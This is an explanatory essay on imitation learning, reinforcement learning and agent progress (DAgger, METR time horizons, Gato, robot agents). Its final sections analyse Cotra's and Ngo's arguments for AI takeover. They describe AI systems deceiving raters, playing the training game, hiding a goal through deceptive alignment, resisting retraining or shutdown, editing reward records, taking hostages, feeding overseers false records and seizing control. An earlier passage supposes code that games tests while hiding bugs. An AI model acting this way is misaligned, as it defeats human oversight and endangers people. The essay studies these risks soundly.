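Typing differs from the light switch example because the backspace key can undo mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's argument gives a much better bound when mistakes are repairable. If no single error adds more than $u$ to the cost, assuming the expert takes over right afterward, the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself gets into. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate as before, the extra cost over a 1,000-step task is at most 5. A typo is repairable in this sense, but deleting a customer database that has no backup is not.

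An imitator struggles to keep its error rate low after a mistake, because experts make few mistakes and recordings of them contain few examples of recovery. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* describes the quadratic growth of error with task length as an inability to get back on track after a mistake.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers let the imitator act and have the expert supply the right action for each situation the imitator reaches. They add those answers to the data, retrain and repeat. Under the right conditions, the expected total loss then grows in proportion to the length of the task. DAgger beat earlier methods in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human, and in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

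In DAgger, the learner practices the task and an expert gives the correct action at every step, without any reward. This matters for the 2022 forecasts because compounding error means an agent needs experience of its own mistakes, but RL is only one way to provide it. RL often takes less human work. For the duplicate-records program, DAgger would require someone to supply the right keystroke for up to 2,000 screens, and to do so again and again as the model changes, while RL needs only one score per attempt.

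Practice doesn't solve the problem in every case either. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) studied how an imitator's shortfall depends on the number of demonstrations. With a deterministic expert and no practice, the shortfall is at most about $|S|H^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible situations, $H$ the length of the task and $N$ the number of demonstrations. A task ten times as long therefore takes a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. In the worst case, being able to question the expert doesn't improve on this. Those worst cases are carefully constructed, and a more practical problem is that a network may be unable to copy its expert exactly, however much data it has. Much of the earlier theory assumed that it could. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) identifies a condition under which imitation algorithms can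 still avoid quadratic growth.

How well a real model does on long tasks therefore depends on how often its errors are fatal and how well it recovers from the rest, and the theorem doesn't determine either. OpenAI credited RL with making Operator, its web-browsing agent, better at correcting errors, which is some evidence that RL helps with recovery.

### Paying for results on long tasks

Company incentives are the simplest of the three reasons and have held up best. Cotra expected Magma's engineers to be dissatisfied with any model that couldn't find clever ways to reach difficult, open-ended goals, and to design training tasks that call for long-range planning. She also expected outside pressure, because if enormously powerful systems are possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to build them, and everyone else will feel some need to get there first. These incentives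 would exist even if imitation worked, since a company whose imitative models already matched its staff would still have a reason to reward the models that got more done. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero is a clear example, since it rewarded the model almost entirely for correct final answers.

But rewarding results takes more computation as tasks get longer. Cotra had put this at the center of her 2020 draft report on biological anchors, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. One of the report's main quantities is the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model has to process before it is clear whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. The horizon can be as short as about one word for next-word prediction, but could be months or more for running a company. Other things equal,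 the computation needed for training is proportional to the horizon length.

Suppose a skill takes a million episodes to learn. If each episode lasts a minute, the model needs about 1.9 years of experience, which 10,000 copies working in parallel can collect in 100 minutes. If each lasts a month, it needs about 82,000 years of experience, and 10,000 copies would take more than eight years to collect it. Doubling the number of copies would halve the wait but not lower the cost of training. A model that works faster than a person would reduce both the total experience time and the wait, except where it has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a chemical reaction or a customer's decision.

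The calculation assumes that a month-long episode teaches as much as a one-minute episode. A single score for a month of actions makes it harder to tell which ones were useful, so long tasks would probably require more episodes than the calculation allows for. The calculation could also overestimate the training needed, because a model may learn to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes on hour-long tasks, then use the same skills on month-long ones. In that case, nobody would have to run a million month-long episodes. Much of the disagreement over whether Cotra's recipe could produce a scientist is about how well skills transfer from shorter tasks to longer ones.

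Developers can also shorten the horizon by scoring the work along the way. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organization Ought, argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They wanted developers to build AI systems from steps that people can understand, and to supervise those steps. On usefulness, they argued that the outcome of a long-range forecast or policy decision may arrive too late to train on, but people can judge the reasoning right away. On safety, they argued that a system trained to reason well has less incentive to game a measure of success than a system trained on that measure.

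Jonathan Uesato, who had helped Cotra brainstorm an early outline of her essay, led a test of the idea at DeepMind, published in November 2022 as *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. His team trained language models on grade-school math problems, giving some models feedback only on the final answer and others feedback on the reasoning steps. They counted wrong answers and, separately, right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

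Feedback on final answers and feedback on reasoning steps led to similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on answers took less human labeling. But to get sound reasoning, the team had to supervise the steps or use a learned reward model that imitated such supervision. For example, a model asked how many pens are in two boxes of two might add instead of multiplying and still get 4. Rewarding that answer reinforces the addition, which will give the wrong answer for three boxes of four.

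This result supports Stuhlmüller and Byun's claim that supervising steps produces better reasoning. But the sort of company Cotra had in mind, which looked only at the share of correct answers, would have seen little reason to pay for the extra labels. Grade-school problems are also short, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where a final answer takes weeks to arrive and feedback along the way would be most useful.

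Supervising steps also brings back some of the limit on imitation. A reviewer who mistook AlphaGo's move for a blunder would have marked it down, and the program would have learned not to play it. This limit is higher than the one on demonstrations, because people can often recognize good work that they couldn't have done themselves. Scoring only the result removes the limit, but then nobody checks how the model got there.

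### How far models have come on long tasks

The research organization METR measures how long a task AI models can manage. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a long horizon can still fail some shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt.

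METR's paper introducing the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

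In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

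Longer horizons are evidence about compounding error. Suppose errors that ruin the task occur at a steady rate. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon, and going from o3's 110 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours means cutting the rate of these fatal errors by about 85%. A model could achieve this by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them. METR's 2025 paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. In the bad cases of the theorem, an imitator lacks this ability to adapt to its mistakes.

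By the same formula, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at the 50% standard would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 3.9 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, but the higher standards matter to anyone who plans to leave one unsupervised for a week.

The trend seems more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard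 for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A bigger worry is that the tasks are too tidy. METR designs most of them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and compares the agents with people who are new to the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone grades the work as a whole. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected horizon for September at 80% reliability was 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate from the OpenAI data, which works out to about 12 minutes. Because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, the comparison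 is stronger evidence against the forecasts than against METR's own measurements. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of index alone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) gives further evidence. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its capability index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

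METR's November tests included some of this less tidy work. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The unevenness of recent gains is the best evidence so far that RL produced a good part of them. RL is easiest where a program can check the answer, whereas if larger base models explained all the gains, we would expect the improvement to be spread more evenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up in progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that recent RL training had not focused on, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

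It's unclear from the evidence how large that part is. Companies working hard on coding also collect more code for pretraining, pay for more demonstrations and build better tools for their agents, all of which would help most in the same fields. R1-Zero comes closer to a controlled comparison, since DeepSeek started from a base model and added only RL. But it was trained on problems with short, checkable answers, which are very different from the longest projects in METR's set. Researchers also still dispute whether such training gives a model new abilities or draws out ones it already had.

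## Gato and the case for general agents trained by imitation alone

In May 2022, two months before Cotra's essay, DeepMind published Gato, an agent that could play Atari games, stack blocks with a robot arm, caption images and hold a simple conversation, all with a single set of parameters. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) reported training it entirely by prediction. If a network could learn to act in hundreds of settings by prediction alone, developers might not need the RL stage that the forecasts assumed.

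### How Gato works

Gato is a transformer, like GPT-3, so it takes in a sequence of tokens. The team first had to turn every kind of data into such a sequence.

| Data | How it enters the sequence |
|---|---|
| Text | Words and pieces of words, numbered 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order |
| Button presses | Whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles and motor commands | Values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, then sorted into 1,024 equal bins numbered 32,000 to 33,023 |

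A motor command of 0.5, for example, becomes token 32,768. Each timestep of a robot task contains the camera images and joint angles, then a separator, then the motor commands that followed. An episode is a sequence of these timesteps, and the network processes it as it would a document.

Training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

Here $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $m_l$ is 1 if that token is text or a recorded action and 0 otherwise. Apart from $m_l$, this is the ordinary pretraining loss for a language model, and it has no term for reward. Because of $m_l$, Gato takes images and joint angles as input but is not trained to predict them.

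Some tasks look identical at the start and differ only in their goal. The team therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from an episode in which the same demonstrator did the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, where the result is often visible. To use Gato, the team gives it a demonstration as a prompt, followed by the current observation. Gato produces an action one token at a time, the environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

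Gato has 1.18 billion parameters, less than 1% of GPT-3's 175 billion. The team kept it small so that it could control a real robot without delays. Gato trained on 604 tasks, of which 596 involved controlling something and eight were collections of text and images. On more than 450 tasks, about three-quarters of the total, it got at least half the expert's score, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Half an expert's score is a low bar. On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 games.

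### "It's all about scale now"

Two days after the release, Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was answering an opinion piece in The Next Web comparing Gato to a game console with 600 games stored on it. He thought artificial general intelligence would come from making such models bigger, safer and faster, with better memory and more kinds of data. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* printed the whole thread and a reply from the scientist Gary Marcus, who thought Gato was unreliable in the same way as other large models and that making them bigger would not fix this.

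De Freitas did not claim that imitation was enough. His list of what remained to be scaled included "on/offline", which probably means learning from both live experience and stored data. The Gato team wrote that they had used purely supervised training for simplicity and that Gato could in principle be trained with RL as well.

Reward had also shaped Gato's training data. Much of the control data came from agents that had already learned by trial and error through RL, typically one agent per task. The team discarded episodes that earned less than 80% of the expert's return.

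The team also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games. In the other seven, the RL agents that supplied the data had not beaten the average human either, which shows how much the network depended on them. The full version of Gato usually did worse than the agents it copied, as we would expect from a small network that also had to learn hundreds of other tasks.

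### What transferred to new tasks

A general agent should learn a new task faster because it has learned others. Reed and colleagues tested this by holding four tasks out of training. They had hoped to teach Gato each task through a prompt, but demonstrations were too long for its context of 1,024 tokens, so they fine-tuned it on small sets of demonstrations. They compared four starting points: a model pretrained on all the training data, one pretrained only on data from the same family of tasks, one pretrained only on text and images, and an untrained network.

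On two tasks without images, swinging up a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job, pretraining on all the data worked best. Pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and hurt performance on the assembly job. On a third task, collecting apples in a 3D maze, pretraining on similar mazes was enough, and adding data from other environments didn't visibly help. On the Atari game Boxing, the network without pretraining did better than every pretrained one. The team suspected that this was because Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

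Gato did better in a test with a real robot. All of its block-stacking data showed a robot putting a red object on a blue one. After the team fine-tuned it on 500 human demonstrations of putting a blue object on a green one, plus some simulated examples, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Skills transferred between closely related tasks, but there was little sign that captioning photographs or playing Atari made Gato better at controlling a robot. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) likewise judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from using one framework for all its tasks.

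### Imitating good play, and imitating learning

Google researchers were working on a similar agent at the same time, and theirs did outperform the play in its training data. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one 200-million-parameter network on 41 Atari games. Gato's team had kept only good episodes, but Lee's team used the whole training history of earlier RL agents, from novice to expert play. The network learned to predict returns as well as actions, so it could distinguish good play from bad.

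When the network plays, it first picks a return to aim for, with probability

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \;\propto\; P_\theta(R)\; e^{\,\kappa\,(R - R_{\text{low}})/(R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}})}$$

$P_\theta(R)$ is the network's estimate of the probability of return $R$ from the current position, and $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest returns on the scale. The team set $\kappa$ to 10. Suppose the network assigns a 90% probability to a mediocre return and 10% to one that is higher by three-tenths of the scale. The exponential multiplies the odds of the better return by about 20, which raises its probability to 69%. The network then chooses an action that fits the return it picked. This is return conditioning with adjustable strength, and raising $\kappa$ has much the same effect as lowering the KL penalty in RLHF.

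Averaged over the middle half of the games, the network reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the data it learned from. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games, and in several games its best runs scored higher than anything in the data. It also did better than a single network trained on all the games with ordinary RL, although separate RL agents for each game did best. The single RL network's result suggests that training one network on many tasks at once by trial and error may be difficult, but that network had a different design and, unlike Cotra's Alex, started with no pretraining. Atari games also share a screen format and a set of buttons, so they are a narrow test of generality.

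Neither agent could get better at a new game by playing it unless someone retrained the network. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, thought this was because the networks' inputs during training never showed an agent learning. Gato's data came from agents that had finished learning. The Google data did contain learning, but the network's context covered only four frames of a game, far too few to show an agent improving.

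Laskin's team at DeepMind trained RL agents on thousands of small tasks and recorded each agent's actions and rewards throughout training. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a context covering several episodes. Each agent played better in later episodes, so to predict its actions well, the transformer had to infer from the earlier rewards how the agent would improve.

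In one task, an agent in a dark room has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible combinations of locations, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000. Given a new combination, the transformer explored, found the key and the door, and went to them more directly in later episodes, even though its parameters were fixed. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed. In a simpler test, the agent chose repeatedly among ten levers. Odd-numbered levers usually gave rewards during training, but even-numbered ones usually did in the test. The transformer still learned which lever to pull, so training had taught it more than a habit of choosing odd numbers.

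The method needs a context of about two to four episodes for near-optimal play. That much context is easy to provide when an episode lasts 20 or 50 steps, but Laskin and colleagues named long episodes as the method's main limitation. The result is interesting for the forecasts because plain prediction produced a network that changes its behavior to get more reward. The network never received a reward in training, but it learned from records of agents that did.

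### Robot and game agents since Gato

*RoboCat* (2023) describes DeepMind's successor to Gato, a robot agent that generated more training data for itself. Google then built an agent from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. For RT-2, announced in July 2023, it took a model that already understood images and language and trained it to output robot actions. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the field's "GPT-3 moment". Few later projects tried to match Gato's range, and *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks.

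Some later game agents still rely on imitation. For *NitroGen* (2026), Magne, Awadalla and colleagues collected 40,000 hours of video in which players of more than 1,000 games had displayed their controller inputs on screen. They trained a network to copy the inputs and used no RL. It completed a fair share of short tasks in a range of games. On games left out of training, fine-tuning this network gave a completion rate 10% higher on average, and 52% higher in the best case, than training a new network on the same data. ByteDance's agent in *Game-TARS* (2025) also depends on very large-scale pretraining, with data that include recordings of other AI agents. According to ByteDance, it comes close to human performance on web games it has not seen.

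*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games with a keyboard and mouse. The team first trained a Gemini model to imitate human players. It then used RL on tasks that people had suggested while exploring the games, and rewarded the agent when a program could verify success. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human performance. We can't tell how much of that gain came from RL, because the predecessor was not built on Gemini. In another experiment, Gemini models proposed tasks and scored the attempts, and SIMA 2 learned new skills in an unfamiliar game without human demonstrations.

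A more direct comparison is *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The team started with a robot model that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and had it practice making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. It lost one point for each step and many more for a failed attempt, so fast, successful work scored highest. A second network learned to predict the score from any point in a task. If an action turned out sufficiently better than predicted, the team labeled it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise labeled it negative. They then trained the robot model to predict all the actions given their labels, and gave it the positive label when it performed tasks.

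On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with further training on demonstrations. The robot could make espresso for 13 hours straight. Human experts also stepped in to correct some attempts, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to reward, though the team thought corrections alone would not improve subtler qualities such as speed.

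Five months later the company returned to imitation. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 5 billion parameters to predict the actions in a mixture of human demonstrations, failed attempts and runs by RL-trained robots. Labels gave the speed of each attempt, its quality from 1 to 5, and where the mistakes were. When prompted for fast, high-quality work, the model matched the RL-trained specialists on tasks such as making espresso, with no further training on those tasks. Gato had likewise been trained to predict the actions of specialists trained with RL.

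*GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) reports that robotics researchers have widely adopted RL to get past the limits of demonstrations. *VLRLA* (2026) applies the idea behind Algorithm Distillation to robots, using in-context RL to adapt models after deployment. Most robot models still need some adapting. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers fine-tune its latest models on data from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

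### Whether the recipe still needs reinforcement learning

Gato showed that a network can act competently in many settings without rewards in its own training. Cotra's recipe did not assume otherwise, since Magma used RL to help Alex outperform its demonstrators. Gato's results are consistent with her view, because it learned its best Atari play from agents trained with RL.

The assumption has been fairly accurate as a prediction about developers. Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence both began with imitation and added rewards when they wanted more reliable agents. NitroGen is an exception, but its results are modest.

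π0.7 points to a version of the recipe that the forecasters did not examine in detail. A company could use RL to train many specialists, one for chip design, say, and another for writing software, and then train a single generalist to imitate them. The generalist would never receive a reward. If the software specialist had learned to write code that passes the tests but hides its bugs, the generalist would learn to do the same. But its own training would give it no push to discover new ways of fooling the tests, which is a real difference from Alex. The difference would shrink if the data included the specialists' learning histories, since Laskin's transformer learned from such records to search for reward by itself. Knowing that a model had no RL in its own training is therefore only mildly reassuring unless we also know who produced the behavior it copied, and how they learned it.

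## How the forecasts got from rewarded outcomes to a takeover attempt

Cotra concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not if AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only the most obvious precautions, and if HFDT keeps working as they scale it up. She used "takeover" to mean a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems. Her argument has six steps.

1. By the end of training, Alex understands the world broadly and can make creative plans for reaching distant, open-ended goals.
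2. Alex also understands its own situation, including how Magma trains it and what the people who rate its work believe and overlook.
3. Those people sometimes give a higher reward to behavior they would reject if they understood it.
4. A model can therefore earn more by working out what will get a high rating, and doing that even when it knows the designers want something else, than by being simply honest and obedient. Training pushes Alex toward this behavior, which Cotra called "playing the training game".
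5. After release, Alex changes the world so quickly that people lose track of what it is doing and lose much of their control over it.
6. Once their control is weak enough, Alex can get more reward by seizing control than by pleasing them.

Cotra took the first step as a premise and argued for the other five.

### Why honesty would earn less

People were already rewarding the wrong behavior in much simpler systems. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because this looked like a successful grab from the camera's position. The policy could learn this by trial and error, without knowing anything about cameras or people.

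To illustrate a more knowing deception, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Suppose Alex studies the planets and works out that the Earth goes around the Sun, while its examiners believe that the Sun goes around the Earth. If they ask about this, Alex will get more reward by giving the answer they expect, or at least by softening the truth, than by reporting what it found. Cotra thought it would be very surprising if Magma's engineers had no mistaken beliefs of this sort, including beliefs that certain truths were dangerous lies.

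Training could produce the false answer even if Alex understood nothing about the Church. If the examiners asked the same question often enough, the updates would favor whichever reply scored best. Situational awareness matters for questions the examiners have never asked. If Alex knows what they believe, it can predict which answer about comets will please them and when they are likely to catch a lie.

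Suppose that on one question in a hundred, the examiners give 1 for a falsehood they believe and 0 for the truth, and that every model earns 1 on the rest. An honest model averages 0.99, and a model that plays the training game averages 1. If the examiners sometimes discover a lie and score it −3, lying still raises a model's average score as long as they catch fewer than one lie in four. Even if they catch more than that overall, a model that can tell which questions it is likely to be caught on can still gain by lying only on the others.

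Cotra argued that honesty could at best tie with playing the training game, and only if the training data contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more reward. But a reward advantage of 0.01 is a weak training signal. In a footnote, Cotra distinguished the strategy that would earn the most reward from the one that training would find. Some people had suggested to her that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, which training would settle on even if it earned slightly less reward. She replied that it was dangerous to bet on deep learning being powerful enough to produce Alex but falling short in exactly the way that suited us.

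Cotra expected limited damage in the lab, where Alex would flatter the people judging it, much as employees and politicians do. But she worried that the same strategy might lead to something much worse once Alex had real power.

### From flattery to seizing control

Cotra compared Magma's researchers after the release to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of events up to 2022. The researchers would no longer be able to judge particular decisions, such as how many parts a factory should make, so they would base rewards on crude signs like rising profits.

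Magma could not give Alex the highest reward all the time, because training works by rewarding better results more than worse ones. If every attempt earned the maximum, each return would equal the average, and a policy-gradient update would be zero. Alex could therefore always get more reward by setting its own than by earning it from Magma.

Suppose Alex gets an average reward of 0.8 while it cooperates, and would get 1 after a successful takeover and 0 after a failed one. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected reward than cooperating once the chance of success passes 80%. If Magma punishes failed attempts with −1, the threshold rises to 90%. Cotra expected a company in Magma's position to penalize a failed attempt heavily. She thought this would probably make Alex more patient and leave researchers with fewer warning signs.

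This comparison counts reward that arrives after the takeover, but in Cotra's setup, training maximizes reward only up to the end of the current episode. So either an episode would have to be long enough to include a takeover, or Alex would have to pursue reward over a longer period than it was trained on.

Cotra admitted it was unclear exactly what a reward-seeking Alex would maximize. If it was the number in Magma's records, Alex could seize the datacenter and edit the number. If it was the scores people entered, Alex could take those people hostage. If it was their belief that Alex was doing well, Alex could feed them false records. She expected most of these goals to lead to a takeover eventually, as Alex grew more powerful.

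A takeover of this kind would be a case of a model generalizing well, unlike the failures engineers usually worry about in new conditions, such as an image classifier trained on clear photographs misreading a blurry one. Alex would succeed at what it was trained to do, finding the plan that earned the most reward. This is why Cotra expected the risk to grow with scale. Larger models trained on broader data are better at applying a lesson such as "don't say racist things" in new situations, but they would also be better at continuing to maximize reward.

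### If Alex wants something other than reward

People disagree about whether a model trained on reward comes to seek reward, but Cotra did not think her conclusion depended on the answer. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people want money, companionship and prestige. Alex might likewise end up with a mixture of motives only distantly related to reward. Magma would then be like a company trying to control an advanced alien species. Whatever Alex wanted, it could probably get more of it if Magma could no longer retrain it or shut it down.

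This second branch of the argument is a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Like the coffee robot example, it applies only to motives that extend well beyond the current task. A copy of Alex that cared only about finishing the spreadsheet in front of it would gain little from a takeover.

Ngo gave more attention to where such motives would come from. His August version describes three phases. The network first learns to plan toward several goals. It then pursues them with situational awareness, taking into account how people train and judge it. Finally, the goals generalize to situations that people can no longer supervise.

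In the later paper, Ngo and colleagues say a policy has a goal if it consistently chooses behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to outcomes it favors. They expect a policy to be more likely to learn a goal that is consistently correlated with reward, whether or not the designers intended that goal. If raters make the same mistake across many tasks, the policy may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. It may also learn to pursue the means by which it is rewarded, such as the number a supervisor records. Or it may come to value something that helps with many tasks, such as acquiring resources. The last two could happen even if every rating were correct.

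In one experiment the paper cites, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training, there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent still competently collected keys, even though it could no longer use most of them. The designers had rewarded the behavior they intended, but the agent had learned to pursue keys instead of opening boxes.

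Ngo and Cotra therefore differ, mostly in emphasis, on how much it would help to improve the ratings. Perfect ratings would remove the mistakes that Cotra started from, but an agent could still learn the wrong goal, as the one with the keys did. Ngo's paper also discusses mistaken ratings, and Cotra's second branch is about goals that differ from reward.

### How training could protect a bad goal

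Normally, a policy that acts on a bad goal during training gets a low reward, and the update makes the behavior less likely. Situational awareness could change this. Ngo and colleagues argue that a policy with a long-term goal would have two reasons to earn high reward, whatever the goal was. People would be more likely to trust and release it, and gradient descent would be less likely to change its goal. Behaving well mainly for reasons like these is called deceptive alignment.

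Suppose a policy values acting on its own goal at 1 per episode, and training would remove the goal after ten such episodes. If the policy instead does what its trainers want, it gets nothing it values during training, but it has a 50% chance of keeping the goal and acting on it in 1,000 episodes after release. A policy that considers only the current episode acts on its goal and soon loses it, while one that looks ahead compares 10 with an expected 500 and behaves well. Training would then reward the good behavior and reinforce the bad goal behind it.

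The paper mentions a crude precursor from artificial life. Digital organisms evolved to recognize when researchers were evaluating them, stopped an unwanted behavior during the evaluation and resumed it afterward. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave well during training and badly in deployment, using the date to distinguish the two. In the largest models, the bad behavior often survived later safety training. The experiment is good evidence that such behavior can persist, but because the researchers trained it in deliberately, it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would create it.

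### Benevolent goals and moral rules

Cotra thought Alex might also come to care about people, and that this was potentially more likely than a completely random goal such as making paperclips, because a drive to help would have earned reward early in training. Once Alex understood its situation, though, lying would sometimes have earned more reward than honest help. A benevolent Alex would have had to play the training game as well as an Alex with any other goal, or training would have kept pushing it away from benevolence. It would then have behaved in the lab just as it would have with a completely different goal, so the training data would give no reason to expect the benevolent goal in particular.

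Cotra's account of which goals training would produce is one of the weaker parts of her case. Many goals may fit the same behavior without being equally likely. She said the natural biases of neural networks and gradient descent would determine which goal a model learned, and thought it unlikely that these biases would work in our favor. But nobody knew in 2022 which goals they would favor.

Deceptive alignment could also preserve a benevolent goal, if a far-sighted policy protects whatever goal it has when it comes to understand its training. The outcome would then depend heavily on whether Alex learned to care about people before it learned how they graded it. Pretraining makes this order less likely, because the text a model reads before its first reward can teach it how developers train models.

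Cotra thought that if Alex had bad goals, its morals might lead it to limit the collateral damage of a takeover but still allow the takeover. She had heard the argument that models willing to do great harm should be as rare as psychopaths, because most ambitious people don't kill or steal to get what they want. She answered that Alex's copies would be under the nearly absolute control of a group that didn't share their values, and that people in that position wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel.

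Ngo and colleagues were more worried about loopholes. They considered a policy that had learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. Suppose it recognizes 99.9% of dishonest plans as dishonest. If it considers 10,000 dishonest plans, it will mistake about ten for honest ones, and it will choose one of those if that plan would make more money than any honest plan.

The loophole argument is more convincing for honesty than for takeover. Plenty of business plans are nearly honest, so a slightly wrong idea of honesty will let some dishonest ones through. But even a rough rule against harming people would exclude a violent coup. A gradual takeover would be harder to rule out, because each step could look like ordinary delegation. Ngo and colleagues describe AI assistants that gain responsibility for more and more decisions, partly by manipulating their users, until they effectively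 control large organizations.

### Which steps need reinforcement learning

The older risk arguments assumed a machine that pursues goals, but a model can plan well without pursuing any. A stronger version of GPT-3 would write better plans for the characters in its stories without pursuing their goals after the story ended.

In Cotra's scenario, RL gives the model, Alex, something to plan toward, because it scores Alex on the results of long series of actions across many different tasks. Training therefore favors a policy that predicts the consequences of actions and chooses the actions with the best consequences. Reward, or some other goal correlated with it, corresponds to the coffee in Russell's example, and Magma's power to retrain Alex or shut it down corresponds to the off switch.

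| Step | Could it hold for a model trained only by prediction? | What RL adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad competence and planning | Largely, because the model learns from the writing of people who plan | Practice on long tasks, and plans that no person has shown it |
| 2. Situational awareness | Yes, because text on the web explains how developers train models | Experience of the raters, and reward for using what it knows about them |
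| 3. Mistaken ratings | No, because nobody rates its output | Ratings, some of them wrong |
| 4. Playing the training game | No, because the loss depends on a fixed text | More reward for pleasing raters than for being honest |
| 5. Weaker human control | Yes, if the model is capable enough and companies use it widely | Nothing directly, apart from greater capability |
| 6. Seizing control as the best move | Only if it gets a goal from a prompt or from a character it imitates | A possible source of goals that persist from one task to the next |

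Cotra's argument depends on RL most heavily at steps 3 and 4. Those steps don't require rewards to be based on final results, since a person who rates each part of Alex's reasoning can also be wrong. Rewarding results matters more at step 6, because it trains Alex to choose actions whose benefits come much later.

Ngo's argument depends less on RL, and he doubts in a footnote that avoiding RL would make much difference to alignment. In his August version he also thought that GPT-3 might pursue goals even without RL. The later paper also allows that networks trained only by prediction may have goals, since they learn partly by mimicking people who have them.

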